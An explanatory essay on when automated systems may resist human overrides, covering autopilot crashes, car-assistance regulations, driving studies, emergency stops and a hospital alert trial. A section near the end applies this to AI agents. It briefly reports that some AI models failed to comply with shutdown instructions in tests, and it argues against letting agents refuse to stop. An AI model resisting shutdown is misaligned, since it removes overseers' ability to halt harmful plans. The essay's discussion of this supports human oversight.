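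According to the Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994), the son first turned the wheel a few degrees to the left. His father then turned the aircraft with the autopilot's heading knob so that the boy would seem to be flying it. As the autopilot tried to return to the planned course, the son and the co-pilot were holding their control wheels slightly to the right.

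After about 27 seconds, the combined force on the two control wheels reached 11 to 13 kg, or roughly 108 to 128 N. A torque-limiting mechanism then disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons, the surfaces on the wings that make an aircraft roll. The autopilot kept holding the altitude. No light or sound alerted the pilots to the change, and their displays still showed the mode they had selected earlier.

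The manual gave a higher figure for this disconnection, 15 to 17 kg. Two people could also share the force. If each had supplied only 6 kg (about 59 N), the total would have been enough to disconnect the ailerons. The co-pilot could easily have mistaken any change in the feel of the wheel for something the boy was doing.

Initially, the aircraft rolled too slowly for anybody to feel it. The boy noticed first and asked why it was turning. The adults thought it might be entering a holding pattern. About 20 seconds after the ailerons disconnected, the bank reached the operating limit of 45° and was still increasing.

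The part of the autopilot that was still working now made the situation more dangerous, because it kept raising the nose to hold the altitude. For an aircraft to stay level in a steady turn, its wings must produce lift equal to its weight divided by the cosine of the bank angle, which is 1.4 times the weight at 45° and about 1.6 times at 50°. At just over 50°, the recorder showed a load of 1.6 g and the shaking that comes before a stall. The co-pilot started to correct the roll at a bank angle of 63°. Russian Ministry of Transport investigators concluded that he could have succeeded if he had acted while the bank was no more than 40°.

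Later, a force of more than 15 kg on the column disconnected the rest of the autopilot. This time a loud alarm sounded, but the aircraft was already diving steeply. The autopilot had no alarm for the earlier kind of override.

The investigators noted that a Russian airworthiness standard already required a noticeable signal if accidental movement of the controls could switch off the automatic system or change its mode. They also blamed the captain's decision to let his son fly and a lack of training on what happens when a pilot pushes against the autopilot. Because the crash had several causes, an alarm might not have prevented it, but it would have given the pilots about 20 seconds in which the aircraft was still easy to recover.

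### China Airlines 140: the autopilot trimmed against the pilot

A month later, on 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600R crashed while trying to land at Nagoya in Japan. This time the pilots had tried to override the automation and failed. Only seven of the 271 people on board survived, according to a letter from the NTSB (1994).

The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which makes the aircraft abandon its landing and climb. Engine power increased and the aircraft rose above its planned path. He pushed the control wheel forward to get back down. The crew then switched on both autopilots, which were still set to climb.

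The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the official Japanese report, explains why pushing the wheel made things worse. The wheel moved the elevators, hinged surfaces at the tail. In this mode, a push could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevators but did not switch the autopilot off. The autopilot could still move the whole horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface to which the elevators are attached, and it did so to correct what it registered as a departure from the climb.

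The first officer pushed the nose down with the elevators while the autopilot trimmed the nose up with the stabiliser. In well under a minute, the stabiliser moved from 5.3° to 12.3° nose-up. He tried to relieve the pressure with the trim switch on his control wheel, but the switch didn't work while the autopilot was on. The crew got no warning that the two surfaces were working against each other.

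The first officer eventually switched off the autopilots, but this didn't return the stabiliser to its earlier position, and he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. An automatic protection against stalling then increased engine power, which pitched the nose up further. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's reconstruction from the recorders, the captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward, but the aircraft climbed until its nose pointed up at more than 52°, stalled and fell.

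A force limit like those for cars would have missed this danger, because it covers only the push needed to move a control. The first officer was strong enough to move the elevators, and the aircraft levelled off at first. But the longer the first officer pushed, the more time the autopilot had to build up an opposing force elsewhere.

Airbus had developed a change that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed or pulled on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus had recommended the change but not made it mandatory, and China Airlines had not installed it on this aircraft. The aircraft was at about 1,000 feet when the crew switched on the autopilots, so the change would probably have disconnected them. After the crash, the French, Japanese, Taiwanese and US authorities made it mandatory.

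The NTSB recommended a broader rule, that the autopilot disconnect in response to a specified input by the pilot at any altitude and in any mode. It also recommended that the crew get a clear alert whenever the stabiliser was moving. The height limit in the Airbus change may have an advantage, because an accidental disconnection during an automatic landing leaves the crew very little time to take over.

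### What must an autopilot do now?

The current US rule for large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1329, dates from 2006 and addresses all three of these failures. Under it, the autopilot must not create a potential hazard when a pilot applies an override force to the flight controls. An autopilot that trimmed against the pilot, as the one at Nagoya did, could hardly meet that requirement. Each pilot must also be able to switch the autopilot off quickly, using a control on the control wheel or its equivalent, so overpowering it is never the only option.

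The rule doesn't specify a force in newtons. The FAA's advisory circular, which describes an acceptable way of complying, recommends that the autopilot disconnect when a pilot applies a "significant" force, meaning one consistent with an intention to overpower it. A gentle bump against the column while someone gets into or out of a seat should not disconnect it. The circular gives 25 pounds (about 111 N) as a force that has proved suitable on some aircraft when not on approach. It accepts higher forces for some approaches, landings and go-arounds, to reduce nuisance disconnections.

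The aviation figure is more than twice the limit for a car's steering, but the two aren't directly comparable. A pilot can brace against a column, has a disconnect button under one thumb, and at cruising altitude usually has longer to act. A driver who disagrees with lane centring may have only one hand on the wheel and one second to turn it, so there is little reason to apply the aviation figure to cars.

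Aviation's approach to alerts would be easier to copy. When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a visual and audible warning that is timely and distinct from every other cockpit warning. In normal conditions, disengagement must also cause no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path. With these safeguards, an accidental disengagement is still a nuisance, but the pilots should know about it and have a stable aircraft to take over.

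The rule gives pilots weaker protection when the autopilot only partly disengages. It requires the aircraft to indicate its current mode and any change or reversion, and the position of a switch does not count as an indication. A lever like the one on the L-1011, which stayed in place after the altitude hold had disengaged, would therefore not be enough. But the explicit requirement for a sound applies when the autopilot itself disengages, and on Eastern 401 it was still on.

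## Should a system ever be allowed to resist an override?

At Nagoya the autopilot worked against the pilot, and aviation authorities responded by making it give way sooner. But sometimes the person makes the mistake. If a driver steers out of the lane towards a car they haven't seen, a system that always gives way will let the two cars collide.

Designers can let the human always prevail, so that the system may warn the driver but never opposes the driver's input. Or they can use one of the two kinds of protection that Inagaki and Sheridan compared. Soft protection resists the input but lets the driver push through, while hard protection blocks it.

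*機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?"; Inagaki, 2018) describes two ways a car can block a driver's lane change. It can lock the steering, or it can let the driver turn the steering wheel while it controls the road wheels independently to stay in its lane.

Regulators have worried that drivers will stop paying attention if a car corrects their mistakes. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) describes how this concern shaped early automatic braking in Japan, which carmakers designed to make collisions less severe rather than to avoid them. Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on automatic braking. It acts for only a few seconds in a rare emergency, so they would be risking their lives for almost no benefit. This argument is weaker for a system that blocks lane changes, because a driver who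 trusted it could save a little effort every day by not checking the mirrors.

### When may a car block its driver?

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires that a driver "in all circumstances have his vehicle under control". Inagaki notes that a car that automatically corrects the driver doesn't fully fit this principle. Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which government, industry and universities have run since 1991, adopted a guideline that drivers should be able to override any assistance while it is acting. This guideline permits soft protection but not hard protection.

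UNECE takes the same position in UN Regulation 171, its rule for Level 2 cars, which defines assistance as something that works "without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any given time".

Regulation 157, for Level 3 cars, is different. Its introduction promises that the driver can override the system "at any time", but UNECE then makes two exceptions for emergencies:

- Under paragraph 6.3.6, the car may reduce or suppress the driver's input on any control if it has detected that this input would create an imminent risk of collision.
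- Under paragraph 6.2.5.3, a car that is already carrying out an emergency manoeuvre may delay switching off until the imminent risk has gone.

Suppose a driver looks up from a film, panics and turns the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane. The first exception lets the car ignore the turn. If the next lane is empty and the car correctly detects this, the exception doesn't apply, even if the driver has no good reason to swerve.

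The second exception is broader because the driver's input doesn't have to be dangerous. The wording of the exception also doesn't exempt the off switch, so a deliberate press may take effect late. UNECE sets no limit in seconds on this delay. A collision risk counts as imminent when the car would have to brake at 5 m/s² or more to avoid it. For a car travelling at 130 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, the risk is imminent at any distance up to about 130 m. If the car then brakes at 8 m/s², it takes 4.5 seconds to stop, and the driver might have to wait that long.

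Both exceptions are optional, so a manufacturer can still build a Level 3 car that always yields to an override. They also fit the way Level 3 divides the work between the driver and the system.

### Does blocking the driver prevent more collisions?

*Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) used a driving simulator to compare a warning sound, soft protection and hard protection for drivers who were about to change lanes into a car in their blind spot. Hard protection prevented collisions more effectively than soft protection.

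In *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Muslim and Itoh give collision figures for a similar comparison. They divided 40 drivers into four groups, and each driver faced four dangerous lane changes at motorway speeds. The systems could detect every hazard.

| Type of help | What it did | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27 of 40 |
| Soft protection | Raised the steering torque from 1 to 9.6 N·m | 10 of 40 |
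| Hard protection | Ignored the driver's steering | 0 of 40 |
| Adaptive | Blocked the driver when the hazard was in the blind spot and stiffened the wheel otherwise | 5 of 40 |

A torque of 9.6 N·m on a wheel with a radius of 0.19 m is about 50 N at the rim, roughly the most that UN rules let a Level 2 car require for an override. A quarter of the lane changes under soft protection still ended in a collision, so making the wheel as heavy as the limit allows won't stop every driver who is determined to change lanes.

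But these drivers never faced a hazard the system had missed or a maneuver it had wrongly blocked. An earlier experiment by Muslim and Itoh included hazards the systems could not handle. In one scenario, a fast car that the system could not detect approached from behind. In another, the driver or the system abandoned a lane change because of a car in the blind spot, and the vehicle ahead then stopped suddenly. Drivers with soft protection had 39 collisions in 96 trials, and drivers with hard protection had 43. The difference is small enough to be chance, but hard protection had no advantage here.

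The second scenario shows how a correct block can become a mistake a moment later. While hard protection was active, the driver could control only the car's speed. In a similar example from Inagaki's 2018 article, a petrol tanker brakes hard just ahead and the driver can't stop in time. Swerving into the next lane might mean hitting the car approaching there, but the driver may reasonably prefer that to hitting the tanker. A system that checks only the next lane will block the swerve.

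Training may achieve some of what blocking does. Muslim and Itoh had 42 people drive with the adaptive system on three days over several weeks, with practical lessons before the last two drives. On the first day, the drivers had 77 collisions in 168 trials without the system. With it, they had 26, then 8, then none. But they faced the same kinds of hazard each time, so some of the improvement probably came from knowing what to expect.

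The evidence on whether drivers will accept a block is mixed. Itoh and Inagaki found that drivers accepted hard protection as much as the other two kinds of help, but drivers in Inagaki's earlier experiments had not fully accepted it. In Muslim and Itoh's study, drivers trusted the adaptive system more than the one that always blocked them.

Drivers may be more willing to accept a blocked override when they can see a reason for it. Kuriyama, Homma and Kodaka (2024), in *Subjective Acceptability of Canceling a Driver Steering Intervention during Emergency Manoeuvre*, tested a simulated Level 3 car that cancelled the driver's steering while it braked in an emergency. With another vehicle alongside, 4 of 8 people were at least slightly satisfied, while with nothing alongside, 7 of 10 were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. These groups are tiny, but the second group's dissatisfaction was reasonable,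 since steering into an empty lane may be a good way to avoid a crash.

### What do drivers do when a car swerves by itself?

A lane-change system resists something the driver has chosen to do, whereas drivers often resist automatic emergency steering without choosing to. In *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention* (2015), Fricke, Griesche and colleagues put 40 people in a simulator where the car steered to reduce the harm from a collision. Most gripped the wheel hard or steered against the car, and most did not realise afterwards that the car had steered. Fricke and colleagues compare the drivers' reaction to a reflex. When they told the drivers to hold the wheel loosely on a second run, significantly fewer held it hard.

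Many of these pushes were accidental by the definitions used for lane centring. The drivers didn't know that the car had done anything, so they weren't objecting to the swerve. This is the strongest case for ignoring an input, since the push is not evidence about whether the swerve is a good idea.

Engineers at the German Aerospace Center tried to find a design that would ignore the reflex but still let drivers cancel a needless swerve. *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*, by Hesse, Schieben and colleagues, reports three experiments. In each, an obstacle appeared so late that the driver could avoid it only by steering. All 40 drivers who had no help hit it. Some drivers also experienced a false alarm, in which the car swerved left for no reason. They were counted as recovering if the car moved less than 85 cm sideways.

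| Design | Collisions avoided when the swerve was right | Drivers who recovered when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator: the car turned the wheel with up to 9.9 N·m and the driver could resist | 12 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Test track: the car turned the wheel and the driver could resist | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Test track: the car ignored the driver's steering for at least half a second | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
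| Simulator: the car ignored the driver until they steered more than 22° against it | 37 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

The test-track car was a Volkswagen Passat with steer-by-wire. In the collision test, it travelled at 50 km/h and steered in response to a virtual obstacle on a digital map. In the false-alarm test, it travelled at 30 km/h. When it ignored the driver's steering for half a second, it avoided almost every collision, but in the false alarm it moved an average of 1.82 m to the left, which could put it in front of oncoming traffic on a two-way road.

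The 22° rule was designed to separate reflexes from real objections. On the test track, drivers had steered less than 22° against a correct swerve and more than 22° against a false one. In the simulator, every driver steered past 22° during the false alarm and regained control, but this took about 0.7 seconds on average. At 100 km/h, the car was already leaving its lane by then. Hesse and colleagues calculate that even a reaction within half a second would have been too late.

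The test-track figures can be used to estimate how reliable such a car would have to be. Count the harm of hitting the obstacle as 1, and suppose that a needless swerve does 10 times as much harm on average, because it may cause a head-on crash. Ignoring the driver then reduces the total harm only if:

correct swerves × 14/15 > needless swerves × 10

The car must therefore make almost 11 correct swerves for every needless one. If a driver meets an emergency like this once in 200,000 km, the car can make no more than one needless swerve in about 2.1 million km. Hesse and colleagues also conclude that these designs would need to be extremely reliable, though they don't give a figure.

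Drivers may interfere less when the car is already driving itself. *Do you trust me?* (2023), a study by Virginia Tech and Ford, tested this on a track with a car that seemed to drive itself, but a researcher in the back seat was driving it. Only 2 of 34 participants intervened when the car, travelling at 72 km/h, braked or swerved to avoid a cardboard box. Both used the brake safely. By then the participants had spent about two hours in the car, and the manoeuvres were gentle, at about 0.3 g. They also knew that someone behind them had a second set of controls.

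This fits what Bhardwaj and colleagues saw when their automation took over from people who were already steering, who often gripped the wheel firmly. Level 3 drivers may still intervene, however. *Do you trust me?* cites simulator studies in which 16% to 26% of drivers intervened during critical braking, and more than half intervened when the car was bringing itself to a safe stop.

Whether those interventions do harm depends on the traffic. In *Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles* (2022), Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka studied a simulated Level 3 car that stopped its emergency manoeuvre when the driver intervened. Stopping the manoeuvre reduced the risk of a collision when no vehicle was alongside. Their 2021 paper, *Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level 3 Automated Vehicles*, had suggested that a car may need to suppress steering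 towards a vehicle in the next lane. Their *Second Report* (2023) adds that drivers who intervened while the car was swerving hardest tended to increase the risk. Together, these papers support a narrow exception like paragraph 6.3.6 better than a rule that blocks every input during an emergency.

### Why do Airbus and Boeing limit pilots differently?

Airliners have limits on how steeply they can bank, how much load their wings can bear and how far they can raise the nose relative to the airflow before they stall. Limits like these make up the flight envelope. Airbus and Boeing both use computers to keep pilots inside it, but Airbus has generally chosen hard protection and Boeing soft.

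In normal operation, the computers on an Airbus with electronic flight controls, such as the A320, limit the bank to 67° and the load to 2.5 times normal with the flaps up, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. They also stop the nose from rising far enough to stall the wings. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel starts to push back when the bank passes about 35°, but the pilot can hold a steeper bank by turning the wheel harder.

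The best argument for Airbus's approach is speed. If a mountain appears ahead, the pilot can pull the stick fully back at once, and the computers will provide nearly the steepest climb the aircraft can manage. A pilot with a soft limit has to judge, while frightened, how hard to pull to clear the mountain without stalling the aircraft.

Boeing's approach allows for emergencies that the designers didn't foresee. Certification rules require an airliner's structure to survive 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, so an aircraft with a limit of 2.5 g should withstand 3.75 g for a few seconds. A pilot would rather bend the wings than hit the ground. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and the crew pulled out at around 5 g. The aircraft was badly damaged, but everyone on board survived. However, the aircraft had first rolled far past 67°, so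 a hard limit on bank might have prevented the dive.

Hard limits also depend on the sensors. In 2014, two of the three airflow-angle sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze after the aircraft left Bilbao. Because the two frozen sensors agreed, the computers used their readings and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew stopped the descent by holding the stick back, and later disabled the limit by switching off part of the air data system.

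A system may be too hard to override in practice even when its design lets the pilot do so. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software that relied on a single airflow sensor repeatedly trimmed the nose down. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on their control wheels, or cut power to the trim motor with two other switches. Two crews still lost control, in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died.

### When is resistance justified?

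Making fewer mistakes than people do is not enough to justify letting a system resist an override. Overrides happen only when the system and the person disagree, so the relevant comparison is how often each is right in those cases.

Suppose a system makes the right decision in 9,900 of 10,000 situations. Drivers try to override 60 of its 100 errors and 20 of its correct decisions. The system is right 99% of the time, but in only 20 of the 80 disagreements. If it blocked all 80 overrides, it would prevent 20 mistakes by drivers and leave 60 of its own uncorrected.

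The figures could easily be reversed for drivers' reflexes during emergency steering. The designer needs a record of disagreements between driver and system, with a judgement afterwards about which was right. This is much easier to collect from a system that yields, because when the system blocks a driver's swerve, nobody sees whether it would have worked. Regulation 157 helps a little by requiring the car's recorder to log each time the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input.

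Inagaki and Sheridan also point out that no single threshold for danger will suit every driver. A gap that is too small for a nervous beginner may be safe for a more skilled driver, and engineers tend to choose the cautious setting. The system will then block skilled drivers more often than its average accuracy suggests.

Someone also has to be responsible when a system wrongly refuses an override. If a driver could have avoided a crash but the car ignored the steering wheel, it would be unfair to blame the driver for failing to steer. Hesse and colleagues listed liability in such cases as an open legal question, along with whether a car may disconnect the driver. Regulation 157 has since answered the second question for Level 3 cars. It leaves liability to national law, but the manufacturer has at least shown an authority how the system works before anyone drives it.

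### Does the argument work for AI models?

A general AI model, which can carry out tasks in many fields, is a much weaker candidate for hard protection than an Airbus computer, which compares a measured angle with a fixed limit. To decide whether to obey a stop command, a coding agent would have to judge whether its own plan was good for the user, who is probably pressing stop because that judgement seems to have gone wrong. The same error could then produce both the bad plan and the refusal to abandon it.

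Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent follows a harmful plan in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and that users notice in time and stop it in 90% of those cases. In a million tasks, 100 harmful plans run to the end. If the agent instead refuses to stop whenever it thinks its plan is good, and it wrongly thinks so for 80% of its harmful plans, it refuses 720 of the users' 900 attempts to stop it. The number of harmful plans that run to the end rises from 100 to 820.

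If users also stop 20,000 good tasks by mistake, the agent saves them 20,000 restarts by refusing. But that benefit outweighs 720 more harmful plans only if each plan does less harm than about 28 restarts. Restarting a task may take a minute, whereas losing a home directory can destroy years of someone's work.

Nor is obedience something to take for granted, since some AI models have failed to comply with shutdown instructions in tests.

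As models improve, they may be right in a larger share of disagreements, and resistance could eventually become the better choice for some tasks. The off-switch game allows for this when a machine's estimates are sound and its overseer's judgment is poor. But the person with the stop key is checking those same estimates, and a model's confidence in its plan isn't independent evidence that the plan is good. To justify allowing resistance, a designer would need results from real disagreements in the same kind of work, and a model that does many kinds of work will often be doing one that nobody has tested.

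The person pressing stop may be an intruder, or may not understand what the agent is doing. The organisation that runs the agent can deal with intruders by deciding in advance who is allowed to stop it. It can also decide how the agent should stop if halting halfway would do damage, much as UNECE lets a car finish avoiding a collision before it switches off. In both cases people set the rule and can be held responsible for it, and the agent doesn't have to judge whether a particular stop is wise.

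A model can accept being stopped without having to obey every instruction. If it refuses an order to delete a database, a person with the right access can still delete it another way. If it has already started deleting and refuses to stop, the data may be gone before anyone can save it. There is a reasonable case for letting a model refuse to act, but almost none for letting today's models refuse to stop.

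## What should count as proof that a person means to override?

Even a system that obeys every override has to distinguish overrides from accidents. A sleeve, a bag or a child's hand can press a switch, so one press is weak evidence that a person meant it. A designer can ask for confirmation, but confirming usually takes time or effort, and some people will fail to do it.

| Confirmation | What it adds | What it costs |
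|---|---|---|
| A longer press | Rules out brief knocks | The length of the press |
| A double press | Rules out most single knocks | A fraction of a second, and some people will miss the second press |
| Two simultaneous inputs | Rules out knocks that reach only one control | Almost no time, but may need both hands |
| A hand on the wheel | Shows that the driver can steer | No time if the hand is already there |
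| Eyes on the road | Suggests that the driver has seen the traffic | No time if a camera is already tracking them |
| A typed reason | Makes the person justify the override | Several seconds or more |
| A second person's approval | Gives someone else a chance to spot a mistake | Seconds to hours, depending on who is available |

A driver who presses a switch twice almost certainly wants to turn the system off, but may not be ready to steer. Holding the wheel and watching the road shows that a driver is ready to steer, though they may be happy for the car to carry on.

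How well a double press prevents accidental disengagements depends on whether one stray press makes another more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stray presses hit a switch at random about once an hour. The chance that another follows within half a second is about 1 in 7,200, so requiring a double press would prevent almost every accidental disengagement. But a bag that slides into a switch may bounce and press it twice. If 5% of knocks did this, that 5% would still disengage the system.

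The double press also makes more deliberate attempts fail. If a hurried person misses the switch on 2% of presses, requiring two presses raises their failure rate from 2% to about 4%.

### What must happen before a Level 3 car switches off?

Accidentally pressing the off switch in a Level 3 car could leave nobody driving. UNECE tries to prevent this in paragraphs 6.2.4 to 6.2.5.2 of Regulation 157.

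Under paragraph 6.2.4, the driver must be able to switch the system off with the same control that switches it on. The manufacturer must protect this control against accidental use, for example by requiring a long press, a double press or two separate inputs at once. The manufacturer must also ensure that the driver has control of the steering when the system switches off. UNECE suggests putting the switch on the steering wheel or confirming that the driver is holding the wheel.

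Confirming that the driver is gripping the wheel is better than relying on a button press, because a driver can press a button on the wheel with a thumb while the rest of the hand is off the rim, and a passenger can lean across and press it.

The grip matters because no other system will take over the driving. UNECE doesn't allow the car to change automatically to a continuous function such as lane centring when the Level 3 system switches off. The car may fade out some steering support while the driver gets used to steering again, and automatic emergency braking stays on, but neither replaces a driver. The car must also make a sound when the system switches off, unless a transition demand has already included one, so a driver who brushed the switch by accident should be alerted.

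Paragraph 6.2.5 then limits the other driver inputs that can switch the system off. Apart from special rules for emergencies and severe failures, these are the ways to do it:

| What the driver does | Evidence that they mean it | Evidence that they can steer |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the off switch | A protected input, such as a double press | The switch is on the wheel, or the car detects a grip |
| Steers | A push beyond the override threshold | They are holding the wheel |
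| Brakes or accelerates | An input that overrides the system's control of speed | They are holding the wheel |
| Takes the wheel after a transition demand or during a minimum risk manoeuvre | They respond to the car's request | They are holding the wheel and the car confirms that they are attentive |

Attention is an explicit condition only in the last row, though it also affects how hard the driver must push to override the steering. A driver could therefore hold the wheel, double-press the off switch and keep watching a film. This is a gap, but if the off switch worked only when a camera could see the driver's eyes, sunglasses might stop the driver from switching the system off. Someone who has deliberately turned off the automation also has a good reason to watch the road.

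Taking hold of the wheel is more ambiguous. Drivers may grab it to steady themselves, even after the car has asked them to take over, so it makes sense to check their eyes as well.

### How good is a hand or a glance as evidence?

The older UN rule, Regulation 79, requires driver assistance systems to check only whether the driver is holding the wheel, according to *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group. The Dutch Safety Board criticised the regulation for doing too little to keep drivers attentive. ETSC considers the newer rules for Level 2 cars, which also cover visual distraction, a significant improvement, although it objects to one part of them.

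Many of the drivers in the crashes that NHTSA investigated had passed checks for hands on the wheel, which supports the criticism. A camera gives better evidence of readiness, but the designer has to decide where the driver should be looking, because a glance at the speedometer won't reveal a motorcycle alongside.

Regulators are working on this question for a new UN regulation on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend 6.2.2.3.8.1 (b)* (2026) divides the area a driver might need to look at into zones: the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the system and the situation, the driver might have to look at one zone or several. If checking the windscreen and both outside mirrors takes 1.5 seconds, a car at 130 km/h travels 54 m in that time. That delay is acceptable while the automation is still driving safely, but not if the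 driver is trying to correct its mistake.

The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft regulation on 30 July 2026. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a related change that would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157. Manufacturers could then have to meet different requirements for some Level 3 cars.

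### Why does an emergency stop need only one press?

Factory machines have a much simpler rule. The International Organization for Standardization's standard for emergency stops, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must always be available and must override every other function, except that it must not interfere with protective functions such as releasing a trapped person.

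ISO also says that deciding to press the button must not require the worker to think about what will happen next, so the designer has to do that thinking in advance. For example, a machine may need to slow down at a particular rate or shut down in a set order, and a magnetic chuck may have to stay on so that the workpiece it grips doesn't fly loose.

Designers still have to prevent accidental presses, but they mostly do so without asking for confirmation. According to the clauses that the switch maker IDEC quotes in its *ISO13850*, designers should rely as far as practicable on where they put the button, such as away from busy walkways. It should normally be within easy reach, between 0.6 and 1.7 m above the floor. A protective collar is acceptable only if other measures aren't practicable, and no measure may make the button harder to use.

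Putting the stop button in a good location reduces accidental presses without slowing down anyone who wants to stop the machine. A larger share of presses are then intentional, so under the formula for the best threshold, the designer can let a lighter press trigger the stop.

Even reading a label can cause a delay. An emergency stop button is red, any background behind it is yellow, and the button should have no words or symbols on it. According to IDEC, someone who can't read a label may hesitate, and people probably react faster to the colours than to text.

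A single press works only if the button is connected. The emergency stop on a hand-held control unit may look ready even after a worker has unplugged the unit. The standard therefore calls for a way to tell whether the button is active, such as a light that comes on only when it is, and for at least one permanently available button on the machine itself.

To see why machines and Level 3 cars need different rules, suppose a switch receives 100 accidental presses and 20 deliberate ones over several years. Requiring a double press would block 95 of the accidental presses but make one deliberate attempt fail. On a machine that takes ten minutes to restart, this would save about 16 hours of production. Few people would accept that saving if it meant the machine once kept running when somebody tried to stop it, perhaps with their sleeve caught in it.

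With the same numbers in a Level 3 car, the double press is the better choice. Each of the 95 accidental overrides could have left nobody steering at motorway speed. The driver whose double press failed is still in a car that is driving itself, and can normally try again.

ISO's rule also applies only to machines where an emergency stop would reduce the risk.

### What if a frightened person grips harder?

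An emergency stop helps only if someone can reach it and thinks to press it. A worker programming a robot may stand next to the arm, holding a portable control unit. If the arm moves unexpectedly, the worker may be too startled to find the stop button.

Many of these units have a three-position enabling switch, which the worker holds while the robot moves. In IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2020), the International Electrotechnical Commission defines its positions:

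- When the worker isn't pressing the switch, its contact is open and the machine can't run.
- When the worker presses it halfway, the contact closes. A separate control can then start the machine.
- When the worker presses it all the way, the contact opens again and the machine stops.

The last position exists because of how people react to a fright. According to IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, they either let go or hold on more tightly, and nobody can predict which. An ordinary switch that runs the machine while pressed would keep it running if the person held on more tightly.

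When a worker relaxes their grip on a fully pressed switch, it also passes back through the middle position, which could set the robot moving again. *Operation of enabling switches*, a page from a product manual, quotes the electrical standard for machines, which requires the enabling function to end when the switch returns from the fully pressed position to the middle.

With this design, the robot moves only while the worker keeps confirming that it may, so nobody has to prove that they meant to stop it. A tired or slipping hand will also interrupt the work, but the robot can soon start again.

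The same grip can call for the opposite response in a car, because a car heading for an obstacle can't safely stop where it is, as a robot arm usually can. Many of the drivers Fricke and colleagues tested gripped the wheel hard when the car swerved to reduce the harm of a collision. If the car had treated this as an order to stop steering, it would have abandoned a useful manoeuvre.

### What happened when a hospital made an alert hard to override?

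Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on how people respond to strict confirmation requirements. When a doctor orders two drugs that interact dangerously, the ordering software can show a soft alert, which the doctor can dismiss, or a hard stop, which blocks the order.

In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published a randomised trial of a safeguard against prescribing warfarin, which reduces blood clotting, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications. According to Penn Medicine, a "nearly hard stop" blocked the second drug unless the clinician certified that the patient needed the combination, and the researchers deliberately made certifying this inconvenient.

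The trial ran at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia from August 2006 to February 2007. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to get either this alert or the usual intervention, a call from a pharmacist about the risk. The clinicians wrote about 8,800 prescriptions for the two drugs, which led to 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

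| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

After statistical adjustment, the odds that a clinician would reorder the drug were about an eighth as high with the inconvenient block as with advice from another professional. The 95% confidence interval ran from about a twentieth to a third, so even the smallest effect in that range was large.

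The alert also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two of whom were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. The university's research ethics board ended the trial early. It had at first refused to approve the study because the alert seemed so certain to work that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical.

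Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed patients. Penn Medicine says none of the four patients was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the alert "actually hurt people". Strom may have been counting the delay itself as a harm.

If clinicians who got the new alert had responded like the comparison group, about 26 of their 194 alerts would have produced the desired response. The alert therefore prevented about 85 more reorders and caused one known dangerous delay for every 21 of those. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of the 85 would have caused serious bleeding. If one in 50 would have, the alert prevented about two cases of serious bleeding.

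The trial's measure of success couldn't settle this, because it counted a response as desired even if the patient urgently needed the drug. By that measure alone, the alert looked like a fourfold improvement. The researchers discovered the harm only because they were also monitoring patients.

### How often do clinicians override softer alerts?

Clinicians override soft alerts very often. *Risk assessment tools for QT prolonging pharmacotherapy in older adults*, a review of ways to prevent a drug-induced heart rhythm problem, reports that clinicians overrode 77% of the relevant alerts. The evidence for this is limited, because the review found only three studies of ordering systems with such alerts. One compared software versions from 2005 and 2007, and none measured illness or deaths.

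A high override rate could mean that clinicians are ignoring good warnings or that most of the warnings are unnecessary. Suppose that 10% of the orders that trigger an alert are mistakes. If clinicians click through 77% of all alerts without reading them, 10% of the orders they push through are still mistakes, so the click is no evidence that the order is safe. But if they read each alert and override 90% of the unnecessary alerts and 20% of the correct alerts, only 2.4% of the orders they push through are mistakes. Their override rate would be 83%, higher than the 77% for clinicians who don't read the alerts.

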